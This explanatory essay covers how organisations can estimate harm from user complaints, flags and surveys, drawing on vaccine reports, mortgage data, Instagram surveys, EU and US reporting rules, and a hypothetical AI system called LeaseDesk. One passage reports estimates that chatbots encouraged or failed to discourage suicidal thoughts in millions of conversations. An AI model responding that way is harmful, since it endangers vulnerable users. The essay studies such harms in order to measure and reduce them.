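Let r be the share of the whole population that reports, and k the group's reporting share divided by its base share. By Bayes' rule again, P(R | G) = r·k. Solving for I gives

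I = (r·k − f) / (t − f)

Dai and colleagues divide t and f by r, so that only their size relative to the average matters. In their example, k is at least 1.5, people in the group who suffered no harm report at the average rate, and those who suffered harm report at twice that rate. The share of the group that has suffered the harm is therefore at least (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), or half.

The figures from the previous section give a less dramatic answer for LeaseDesk. There, 30% of wrongly rejected applicants complained, as did 3% of the others, which makes r about 4.08%. For people with common surnames,

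I = (0.0408 × 1.75 − 0.03) / (0.30 − 0.03) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of their rejections are mistakes, compared with 4% overall, which is a relative risk of 3.8. The earlier figure of 1.4 was therefore a correct but loose lower bound. It was loose because applicants whom LeaseDesk rejected correctly also complain, and they come from every group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

The estimate is fragile, though. If 6% of correctly rejected people with common surnames complain, rather than 3%, the estimate falls from 15% to about 5%. Northgate can remove most of this uncertainty by checking the complaints. With the original figures, it would find about 14 correct complaints from people with common surnames and 4 from everyone else. It still wouldn't know how many wrongly rejected people in each group didn't complain.

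### Checking after every report

Complaints arrive one at a time, and Northgate wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If it ran an ordinary significance test after each complaint, the overall risk of a false alarm would grow with every test. A sequential test accounts for this repeated checking.

Dai and colleagues try three such tests, and the one that seems to strike the best balance works like a series of bets. Suppose Northgate wants to know whether people with common surnames file more than 1.4 times their base share of complaints, which would be 28%. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next complaint will come from one of them. Each complaint multiplies its money by

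1 + λ·(x − 0.28)

where x is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the stake. With λ at 0.35, a complaint from the group multiplies the money by about 1.25, and any other complaint multiplies it by about 0.90. If the group's true share is 28% or less, Northgate cannot expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it will ever reach 10 dollars to 10%. Northgate can therefore look at its winnings after every complaint and raise the alarm at 10 dollars, knowing that the risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. In the full version, an algorithm adjusts λ as the reports come in.

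To watch 29 groups at once, Northgate would place a separate bet on each and raise the alarm when any one of them reached 290 dollars instead of 10. Because winnings compound, this delays the alarm less than the 29-fold increase might suggest. Small groups are a bigger problem, because the test tends to flag the larger of two equally over-represented groups sooner.

Northgate might still have to wait about three years. If the group's true share is 35%, reaching 10 dollars would take roughly 200 complaints, and LeaseDesk draws only 61 a year from rejected applicants. Lowering the bar from 28% to 20% would cut this to about 40 complaints, or eight months. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it as evidence builds up, and this approach is statistically valid. But an alarm at the lowest level proves little if the group complains even slightly more readily than others.

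### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. All three tests, at every β from 2 to 3, flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. Published studies did not confirm the risk to young men until later.

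The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, the agencies would first have needed doctors' accounts of individual cases to know to look for myocarditis. VAERS also depends less on patients because the law requires manufacturers and health professionals to report, an advantage few AI systems share.

The second trial was harder and more artificial. It used 2019 records of 183,000 mortgage applicants at three of the largest American lenders. The researchers divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated three patterns of complaint. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings, with the true relative risk of the first group the test flagged.

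| β | Who complains | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.2 | Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 |
| 1.2 | Mostly people in financial difficulty | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | Mostly people with healthy finances | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | Everyone refused a loan | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| 1.8 | Mostly people in financial difficulty | 4,629 | 1.76 |

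In one ordering, the slowest combination had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. The test nevertheless found groups with a real disadvantage, even when most complaints came from people the lenders had some reason to refuse. A faster test, with β at 1.6, raised an alarm after only 271 reports when most complaints were unfounded, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, which is hardly a disadvantage.

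Because the researchers had the full records, they could also calculate the true b. For the group that over-reported most, b was 1.4 under the most favourable pattern of complaint, 2.3 if everyone complained, and 2.7 under the least favourable pattern. The value of 1.25 in their worked example would have been too low in all three cases. An administrator who wants a guarantee for every group should therefore assume a much larger b, which will require stronger evidence.

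### Counting complaints and counting people

These methods all compare reports with a known population. Organisations often skip this step and simply count complaints, which can mislead them badly.

In *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, for example, Dourado and Russell (2016) found that 6,852 of the 8,760 noise complaints Reagan National Airport in Washington received in 2015 came from a single house, almost 19 a day. At Denver, one person living 30 miles from the airport filed 3,555 of the 4,870 complaints. Dourado and Russell, writing for a market-oriented research centre, worried that a tiny minority was pushing regulators towards overly strict noise limits.

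People who didn't complain may still have been unhappy. From October 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration sent questionnaires to 40,000 households around 20 airports and received 10,328 replies. According to the FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*, the questionnaire listed aircraft noise as one of 13 possible annoyances, so people did not know that the survey was about airports. At every noise level, more people were highly annoyed than the agency's older data predicted. Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Releases Long Awaited Study on Noise Annoyance* (2021) reports that 60% to 71% were highly annoyed where aircraft noise averaged 65 decibels over day and night, compared with 12% in the older data.

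About three-quarters of the households did not reply, and annoyed people may have been keener to answer, though the disguise should have reduced this effect. The survey also does not measure how many people around Reagan National minded the noise. Still, it shows that a few people can file most of the complaints about a problem that bothers many. An airport that counts every complaint therefore gives one house far too much weight. It can correct this by counting each household once, but it also has to ask people who have not complained, or it may dismiss the problem as one house's and ignore the neighbours.

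A count can also rise because more people use a system. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reports per harm

Exposure means the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these factors in conversations where Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million. In 2025 the figures were 12 million and 4 million. The number of bad responses rose by about 70%, but their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, so someone looking only at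 the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion apps that may behave differently. Allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. A falling rate would also not help the additional people who received a bad response. Regulators need the rate to judge whether a model has improved and the total to decide how many counsellors to fund.

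Northgate knows how many applications LeaseDesk handles, so it can calculate a rate for people like Amira. It can't do this for people like Joel, because nobody has counted the neighbours whom a neglected repair might affect.

### People who never report

The last factor in the formula, reports per harm, is usually the hardest to measure. Research on city hotlines, which residents use to report problems such as fallen trees, offers two ways to estimate it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024), whose work Dai and colleagues cite in their proposal for AIR, use duplicate reports. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there, so the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people in that area report. The team found substantial differences between neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) instead use reports from nearby areas.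 If all the surrounding streets have reported floods, a street with no reports has probably flooded too.

Northgate could use both ideas. If a broken lift draws forty complaints in one building and four in another of the same size, the second building probably under-reports other problems too. If the flats above and below Irene's are damp, an inspector should check hers too. Neither method would help Amira, because nobody else witnessed her rejection and the error has no location to link it to similar ones.

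Even people who use an AI system directly may not report harm, partly because of how companies design the feedback buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. When companies offered a list of problems to choose from, it always covered matters such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put these last options in a submenu or a separate reporting process.

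The researchers then asked 13 eBay users to imagine that an AI feature had gone wrong and to report the problem using a prototype. People readily chose the thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious, some ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support. They saw the thumbs as a vote, which seemed the wrong response to a harm. Adding a flag beside the thumbs confused some people, who could not see how it differed from a thumbs-down. The sample is small and includes only eBay customers, so the study cannot show how common this behaviour is. But it suggests that a company could receive thousands of complaints about tone and very few about serious harm because of where it put the reporting button.

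Some people don't know that they can give feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users, 5 of whom had little experience with complex tasks. When a conversation went badly, the inexperienced users tended to give up, and several said they hadn't realised they could give feedback. The paper also cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback, meaning remarks to the chatbot such as "wrong". Most of these remarks have nothing to do with harm, but if so few people correct a chatbot while talking to it, an administrator should not read much into an absence of formal complaints.

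A better complaint form can raise the number of reports, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next. If Northgate adds a clear "This decision harmed me" button and complaints triple, LeaseDesk may be no worse than before. Northgate should therefore record when it changes the form, and survey a random sample of applicants before and after each change. User flags on social media platforms depend similarly on design.

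### Complaint rights in the European Union

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with "grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. People affected by an AI system can complain even if they don't use it, so Joel would have the same right as Northgate's staff.

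The right already applies. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission has opened an online complaint form. The form covers only systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large platforms or search engines. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, so if LeaseDesk's developer had built it on another company's model, Amira would normally have to complain to her own country's authority. The Commission's form, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, also requires a name and contact details, which may put off a tenant who fears the landlord.

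A more serious limitation is that Article 85 concerns infringements, not harms. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that only part of the Act applies so far. A recent amendment postponed other parts, including the duties on high-risk systems, which will now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The transparency rules already apply, and they cover AI that interacts directly with people. If LeaseDesk had let Tomas believe he was negotiating with a human, he might have grounds for a complaint today, but the extra 90 dollars a month would not be grounds by itself. Joel would have to find a rule in the Act that LeaseDesk broke when it ranked his leak as low priority, and there may not be one.

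## What content moderation shows about user reports

Social media platforms have far more experience with reports from the public than AI developers do. A user flag is a user's report that a post or account is harmful or breaks the platform's rules. *Listen to What They Say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2023) drew on 97.4 million flags that Facebook and Instagram users in France, Britain and the United States filed for "false news" in one month of 2020.

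### From the button to the decision

For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something, most of them from marginalised groups. They usually flagged a post because they judged it morally wrong, and few looked up the platform's rules. Some flagged a post because a friend asked them to. Participants had to pick a category, such as "spam" or "nudity", and chose whichever came closest to their own objection. One wondered how a platform would tell teasing from harassment.

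Users see little of what happens after they report a post. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), software moves content up the queue if it is severe, spreading fast or likely to break a rule. Meta then checks the content against its own rules. If the content passes but the user reported it as illegal, a reviewer also considers the law. Meta may remove the post everywhere, block it in one country or leave it up. Zhang and colleagues report that YouTube thanked people for a flag and told them nothing more, while Facebook kept a list of past flags and their status. Some interviewees assumed that a post had been removed because it had disappeared from their own feed.

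The categories describe the post but not how it affected the person who saw it. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, includes an email about this problem from Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and later advised Instagram. His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars, and someone commented "Get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her deeply but did not come close to breaking a rule.

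In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Béjar (2023) told the US Senate that well over 90% of the problems users reported during his first period at Facebook did not technically violate company policy. Half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense involved content that looked harmless to outsiders.

Béjar's team responded by asking teenagers what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, and then offering help that fit their answers. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the form rose from 11% to 82%, although the later form had more steps. The team changed both the questions and the help, so either could explain the rise. Still, the result suggests that a shorter form doesn't always get more reports.

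### Three measures of harm on one platform

Instagram has measured harm in three ways, each with its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User flags | Reports that people file | Everyone who doesn't file one |
| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking content, as a share of all views | Distress over content that breaks no rule |
| Random survey | People who say that something bad happened to them recently | Which post was responsible, and whether their memory is right |

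The most thorough survey was the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which Instagram ran in the summer of 2021. According to Instagram's internal slides (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, the researchers drew 22 common problems from everything users had told the company, including complaints, interviews and app reviews. They then asked each person in a random sample of users about five of these problems, chosen at random. The sample had about 238,000 people, according to The Record.

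For each problem, people could say that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. The option to say "longer ago" is useful because people with an older grievance might otherwise place it in the past week just to have it counted. Anyone who had a problem in the past week then answered questions about one such experience, including where it happened and what they did about it. Most unwanted sexual advances came through private messages, and 94% came from strangers. Across all the problems, people most often responded by blocking or muting the account.

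Each respondent was asked about five of 22 problems, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the past seven days. The share who had experienced any of the 22 was almost certainly higher. But 51.6% is not the share of users who suffered a serious harm, because the problems included excessive advertising, app crashes and posts that too few people saw, as well as bullying and sexual advances.

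Instagram also surveyed a holdout group, users it had excluded from the changes its community teams made in the first half of 2021. People who had received the changes were less likely than this group to report disturbing violent images or trouble with posting, but more likely to worry about their data. The slides list no other significant difference, even though the researchers had made the sample large enough to detect a change of one percentage point. Unlike a simple count of complaints, a holdout group can show whether a company's work reduced bad experiences.

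### The dispute over prevalence

Meta, which owns Instagram, publishes prevalence figures that look far more reassuring. Its first figure for bullying on Instagram, covering July to September 2021, was that five or six of every 10,000 views were of bullying content. Béjar considers such numbers seriously misleading because they count only content that violates the company's rules.

Part of the gap is arithmetic. Prevalence is a share of views, while BEEF measured a share of people over a week. If p is the prevalence and a person sees n posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

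1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.00055 and n at 1,000, this is about 42%. The formula assumes violations are spread evenly among users, which they surely are not, but it shows that a prevalence of 0.055% and a weekly experience rate of 42% could both be correct under the same definition of bullying.

The size of the gap therefore doesn't prove that Meta's definitions were too narrow. Béjar's better evidence is the older finding that most of what people reported broke no rule. In October 2021 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment or racism violated its policies. That share is the crucial number, and anyone could estimate it by asking survey respondents to identify the post they had in mind and checking it against the rules.

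Béjar also estimated in his email that about 51% of users had a bad experience in a week, 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content removed. Out of 10,000 users, this means roughly 5,100 with bad experiences, 51 reports and one removal. The reporting rate for serious harms was probably above 1%, since people have little reason to report minor annoyances such as advertising. But even if it were 10%, nine in ten of the people harmed would not have reported it.

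Meta rejected the criticism. *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress* (Ortutay, 2023) quotes a company statement saying that surveys like these had led Meta to create features such as warnings on hurtful comments. The company also said it already showed some borderline content to fewer people. A Meta spokesman called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (Afriday News, 2023), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. He added that the survey had not precisely defined an unwanted advance.

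This last objection is weak, because only the recipient knows whether an advance was unwanted. A better reason for caution is an error in the survey results. Béjar wrote in his email that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, but the researchers later corrected the figure to 13%. According to Béjar's notes, the first figure was based only on people who had reported some bad experience. The corrected figure is still alarming, but an error of this size shows why a company should publish its survey methods along with the results.

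### What people mean by "false news"

Etienne and Çelebi, who both worked at Meta, wanted to know why flags for false news were so often wrong. They drew 11,463 flagged items from the 97.4 million, dropped those in other languages or since deleted by users, and read the remaining 8,975 themselves.

| What the item contained | Share of the sample | Likely reason for the flag |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that fact-checkers had confirmed to be false | 7% | Correct report |
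| Another claim that somebody could dispute | 35% | Sincere report |
| Spam, nudity or another violation | 20% | Real problem, wrong category |
| Something hard to classify | 3% | Unclear |
| An opinion, a joke or no claim at all | 34% | Dislike of the post or its author |

They inferred four types of reporter. Some people want to alert moderators to false news, and some want to annoy the person who posted. Others report a real violation under the wrong category. The last group flag posts about troubling situations, such as a post accusing a named man of assault. It is hard to tell whether these people want to protect the man, support the accuser or get the police involved.

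Etienne and Çelebi use their classification to attribute 55% of the inaccuracy to confusion rather than bad faith. They get this figure by adding the 35% and the 20%, which are shares of the whole sample. As a share of the 93% of items that fact-checkers had not confirmed as false, it would be 59%.

Both figures depend on a generous assumption. If an item contained any claim that someone could reasonably dispute, Etienne and Çelebi assumed the user had flagged it for that claim. A user who flagged a true story out of spite would count as sincere. The researchers also sampled about 1,500 items from each platform in each country, although American Instagram users had filed 85% of the flags, so the table does not describe the average flag. The safest conclusion is that many "wrong" flags contain useful information that users reported in the wrong place.

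Researchers trained a simple classifier on about 4,000 Instagram posts to find disputable claims and violations that users had flagged under the wrong category. Its only input was the number of flags each post had received in each of ten categories, such as spam, hate speech and "I don't like it". They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. This one scored 0.56 on disputable claims and 0.63 on violations in the wrong category. The second score rose to 0.84 in France, where most of the misfiled flags concerned spam. These results are modest and come from a small test set, but they suggest that moderators should consider the flags in all categories together instead of trusting the one a user chose.

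The data also suggest that a persistent reporter may be unusually accurate, which complicates the lesson of the airport noise complaints, where one house could dominate the count. Some 43 Instagram users had each filed more than 1,000 flags in three months. One of them filed 1,175 flags about 37 posts. Ten of those posts were in the sample, and fact-checkers confirmed that eight were false. Repeated flags from one user should not count as flags from several people, but Etienne and Çelebi recommend giving more weight to users whose past flags proved relevant.

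### Mass reporting

Filing a flag takes almost no effort, so a group can agree to flag the same person in the hope of getting that person's account suspended. Etienne and Çelebi cite research by the Stanford Internet Observatory on a network of Pakistan-based accounts that used mass reporting to silence critics. Zhang and colleagues mention fans of Chinese celebrities who publicly coordinated reports against critical posts.

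Targets of coordinated flags may lose their accounts without having broken a rule. One person interviewed by Zhang et al. had friends and colleagues who were suspended after hateful users kept reporting them for spam or fake accounts. The interviewee worried that flags could become a weapon against marginalised people. A suspension cuts someone off from their audience and contacts, and Béjar says that people often don't know why it happened. Instagram received 11.9 million appeals against account closures in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored 4.6 million accounts. Automated systems made over 90% of the closures, and Meta's figures do not show how many began with coordinated flags.

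Coordination alone is poor evidence that people are abusing the reporting system. Taylor Swift's fans organised to report pornographic deepfakes of her, and they were right to do so. But coordinated reports are not independent, so each one adds less evidence that a post is harmful. If forty people flag a post because a friend asked them to, a moderator learns little more than the friend's opinion. A platform can therefore use the number of flags to decide how soon to review a post, but should judge the post on its content.

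### The European Union's rules

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content to a platform, which must tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Reports from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise, get priority. Both the person who reported the content and the person who posted it can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. Meta's figures for Instagram in the EU from January to June 2025 show how often each route succeeded.

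| Route | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of illegal content | 414,999 | Meta removed or blocked content in 21% of cases |
| Notices from trusted flaggers | 211 | Meta removed content in 59% of cases |
| Appeals after a failed report about a post | 514,515 | Meta removed content in 8% of cases |
| Appeals after a failed report about an account | 685,300 | Meta removed the account in 31% of cases |
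| Appeals by people whose post Meta had removed | 1,494,708 | Meta restored content in 37% of cases |
| Decisions by independent dispute bodies | 241 | 81% went against Meta, which carried out 23% |

When people appealed Meta's decisions to keep accounts they had reported, Meta reversed nearly a third of those decisions, so an unsuccessful report is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who give up, so the error rate across all reports could be lower.

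Trusted flaggers seem much more accurate than the public, and Meta handled their notices in a median of 10 hours instead of 29. But the table omits 339 of their notices that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram. None of these led to a removal. If all of them concerned Instagram, trusted flaggers' success rate there would fall from 59% to 23%, about the same as for everyone else.

Trusted flaggers also hear from an unrepresentative part of the public. Quint et al. (2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported content through REspect!, Germany's first trusted flagger, and compared them with 1,353 people from a sample resembling the general population. The reporters were more educated, much more politically active and much further to the left. Only 18% said the content had targeted them personally, while 39% were reporting attacks on groups they did not belong to. The survey was voluntary,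 so it probably overstates how committed the reporters are. Even so, a developer who relied on such a channel would learn more about what engaged citizens notice than about what victims experience.

To discourage abuse, the Act also requires platforms to issue a warning and then temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Meta reported no such cases in the first half of 2025. This rule could stop one obsessive person, but not a crowd whose members each file one false notice.

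Compliance has been uneven. KPMG reviewed the audits that large platforms must undergo and found that auditors gave negative opinions most often on the duty to notify people of decisions and their options for redress, in 43% of the 2024/2025 reports. Appeals to bodies outside the platforms are still developing. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, says it accepts cases about content a platform has left up as well as content it has removed, so people whose reports didn't get content removed can also use it. In Portugal, the communications regulator received 98 complaints about digital services in the first quarter of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier, according to The Portugal Post (2026). More than half concerned suspended or removed accounts. The newspaper notes that the rise could reflect worse decisions or greater awareness of the right to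 complain.

Meta's newer figures are similarly ambiguous. The newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) reports that flags for terrorist content on Instagram in the EU rose by almost 38% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while reports on Facebook fell in every major category. Over roughly the same period, Meta cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 to 5,900 as it moved work to AI. The flags alone cannot show whether Instagram became more dangerous.

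### The 48-hour rule in the United States

In the United States, the Take It Down Act is narrower and stricter. It became law in May 2025 and covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI-made fakes. If that person or a representative sends the platform a signed request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't.

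The case for a deadline is strong because such images spread quickly and the victim can do little to stop them. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the Take It Down Act makes it too easy to remove lawful material. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image up, but it isn't liable for wrongly deleting one in good faith. Unlike the Act, American copyright law, which has a similar removal procedure, lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. President Trump added to these worries when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

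A platform could allow counter-notices without delaying removal by taking the image down at once and restoring it later if the request turned out to be false. This would protect victims while giving others a remedy. The Act also does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse. Without these figures, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the rule mainly helps victims or removes lawful posts.

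### From posts to AI systems

An operator has more to lose from upholding a harm report about its own AI system than a platform has from upholding a flag on a user's post. When Instagram upholds a flag, it deletes someone else's post and usually loses little. If Northgate upholds Amira's report, it admits that its own system wronged her and may owe her compensation. Northgate therefore has reason to believe too few reports, whereas a platform facing a legal deadline has reason to believe too many. Northgate could also misuse a rule against unfounded complaints to ignore a tenant who keeps complaining about a real leak. Someone outside Northgate should be able to review the reports it refuses to act on.

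False reports about software also do less damage. A campaign against LeaseDesk could waste the staff's time or lead to a bad change, but it would not silence anybody. The danger is greater if tenants can use LeaseDesk to complain about one another. A complaint about a noisy neighbour is much like a flag, and the neighbour should have a chance to reply before LeaseDesk sends a warning.

The remedy differs too. Removing a post usually stops people from seeing it, but deleting LeaseDesk's rejection email would not give Amira a flat. The Take It Down Act can get a fake image removed from a platform, but it does not require the image generator's developer to change the model.

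The problem with prevalence applies here in almost the same way. If Northgate checked LeaseDesk's decisions only against its own rules, it would miss the harm to Tomas and Joel. It should also ask a random sample of applicants, tenants and neighbours what happened to them in the past month.

Northgate could also use a holdout group. If it isn't sure whether a new way of ranking repairs would help, it could introduce the change in half of its buildings and survey the tenants in both halves. It should not do this with a fix for a known error, such as the record matching that lost Amira her chance of a flat, because applicants in the holdout group would keep being rejected for other people's evictions.

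## Strategic exaggeration and how to discourage it

Strategic exaggeration means overstating a harm to influence the decision that depends on the report. If Northgate repairs the worst leaks first, for example, every tenant with a leak has a reason to make it sound serious. People with real problems may exaggerate just because they expect their neighbours to. It doesn't take an organised campaign, like mass reporting on social media, or unusual persistence, like the thousands of noise complaints from one house.

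### How much a severity rating can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when someone with private knowledge advises a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Economists call this advice "cheap talk" because the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the decision-maker cannot check it. Jiang's lecture slides, *Module 4* (2025), solve a simple version of this model that fits Northgate well.

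Suppose the severity of a tenant's problem, m, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Northgate chooses a response y, from 0 for nothing to 1 for an emergency repair, and wants y to match m. The tenant wants a little more:

Northgate's loss = (y − m)²

Tenant's loss = (y − (m + b))²

The bias b is the extra response the tenant would like, here 0.05. If Northgate believed every number, a tenant with a problem of 0.50 would report 0.55. Once Northgate learned to subtract 0.05, the tenant would report 0.60, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

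Broad grades can survive this. If Northgate knows only that the severity lies between two cut-offs, its best response is the midpoint. A tenant who exaggerates must now jump a whole grade, and the response may overshoot what even the tenant wants. The grades are stable if a tenant exactly at a cut-off is indifferent between the responses on either side. For cut-offs a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, this requires

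aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each grade must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 when b is 1/20. If the lowest grade has width w, three grades fill the scale when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is 2/15. Four grades cannot fit, because even if the lowest had almost no width, the other three would take up at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the scale's length is only 1.

| Grade | True severity | Northgate's response |
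|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A bias of only 5% of the scale thus makes a ten-point rating unsustainable. Three grades still cut Northgate's average squared error by 81% compared with hearing nothing. If b is 1/4 or more, no message is credible.

The model loses the most information about severe harm, which is where Northgate needs it most. "Severe" covers more than half the scale, so a tenant at 0.5 gets the same response as one at 1.0.

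The number three may not hold for real complaint forms, because the model assumes that everybody has the same bias, that Northgate knows it, and that nobody minds lying. Honest tenants would make a longer scale more informative. However, cheap talk always has a possible outcome in which people say anything and the listener ignores it (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, MIT). Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such grades exist, but the theorem is correct.

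Still, the model gives Northgate a good reason to use a few clearly described levels instead of a scale from 0 to 10, and to separate the severe cases by facts an inspector can check, such as the depth of the water. Northgate could also ask people to compare problems. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller knows which of two products would suit a buyer better. The buyer would learn nothing if the seller praised both, but can believe the seller's ranking because the seller earns the same from either. The ranking raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if a contractor has time for only one job in Irene's flat, Northgate can ask her whether the damp or the broken heater is worse, and she has no reason to lie because she gets one repair either way.

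### Tenants who understate

Some tenants have the opposite incentive. A tenant who fears that Northgate won't renew her lease may want a smaller response than her problem deserves, so that she doesn't look expensive. With b at −1/20, the widths of the three grades reverse. "Minor" covers everything up to 0.53, and tenants report only problems above 0.87 as "severe".

Tenants' fear of retaliation has some basis. In the United States, retaliation has for years been the most common allegation in the workplace discrimination charges people file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. These charges don't show how many people kept quiet, and tenants may differ from employees, but both depend on the organisation they would be complaining about.

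If some tenants in a building exaggerate harm and others underreport it out of fear, Northgate cannot correct for the exaggeration by discounting every rating, because the frightened tenants' ratings are already too low.

### The whiplash experiment

The Canadian province of Saskatchewan offers unusually good evidence on how money affects reports of harm. People injured in car crashes there could receive payments for pain and suffering until 1 January 1995, when the province switched to a no-fault system without these payments. *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering* (2000) compared 7,462 claims for whiplash, a neck injury caused by a sudden jolt, from before and after the change.

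| Period | Claims per 100,000 people | Median days until the claim closed |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 1994, with payments | 417 | 433 |
| January to June 1995, without | 302 | 194 |
| July to December 1995, without | 296 | 203 |

After the reform, claims fell by 43% among men and 15% among women. Some of the claims that disappeared may have been honest, because someone with a real but mildly sore neck may not bother to claim once there is less to gain. The reform also changed the whole claims process, and the study had no comparison province. Even if every claim that disappeared had been false, 57% of the men's claims and 85% of the women's remained.

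The fall in duration is also ambiguous, because closing a claim is not the same as recovering. Under the old system, a claim could stay open while lawyers argued over the payment. *Association between neck pain intensity, physical functioning, depressive symptomatology and time-to-claim-closure*, a further analysis of 5,398 Saskatchewan claimants, did find that under the old system a 10-point increase in pain lowered the rate at which claims closed by 13% to 24%. But claimants reported their own pain scores, and anyone who exaggerated to the insurer might have exaggerated to the researchers too.

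A rival interpretation is that the injuries were real and the compensation system slowed recovery, perhaps because claimants had to keep proving they were in pain. *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems* (Elbers, Collie and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who go through a compensation process after a crash consistently have worse health, though the reasons are unclear. According to *Overview of findings from a 2-year study of claimants*, repeated medical assessments, lawyers and long claims can all harm health.

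Treatment could be part of the explanation. *Early aggressive care and delayed recovery from whiplash* (Cote, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2007) tested an earlier finding that people who received intensive care soon after the crash recovered more slowly. It looked again at 1,693 people injured in Saskatchewan during the last six months of the old system and, as before, found no sign that such care helped.

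An Australian study, *The association between seeking financial compensation and injury recovery*, casts some doubt on the rival interpretation that the claims process itself slows recovery. People who claimed were in worse health than those who did not at six, 12 and 24 months, but both groups improved at a similar rate. If the process kept slowing recovery, the gap should have widened. But the process might have slowed recovery only in the first six months, or the claimants might have had worse injuries from the start.

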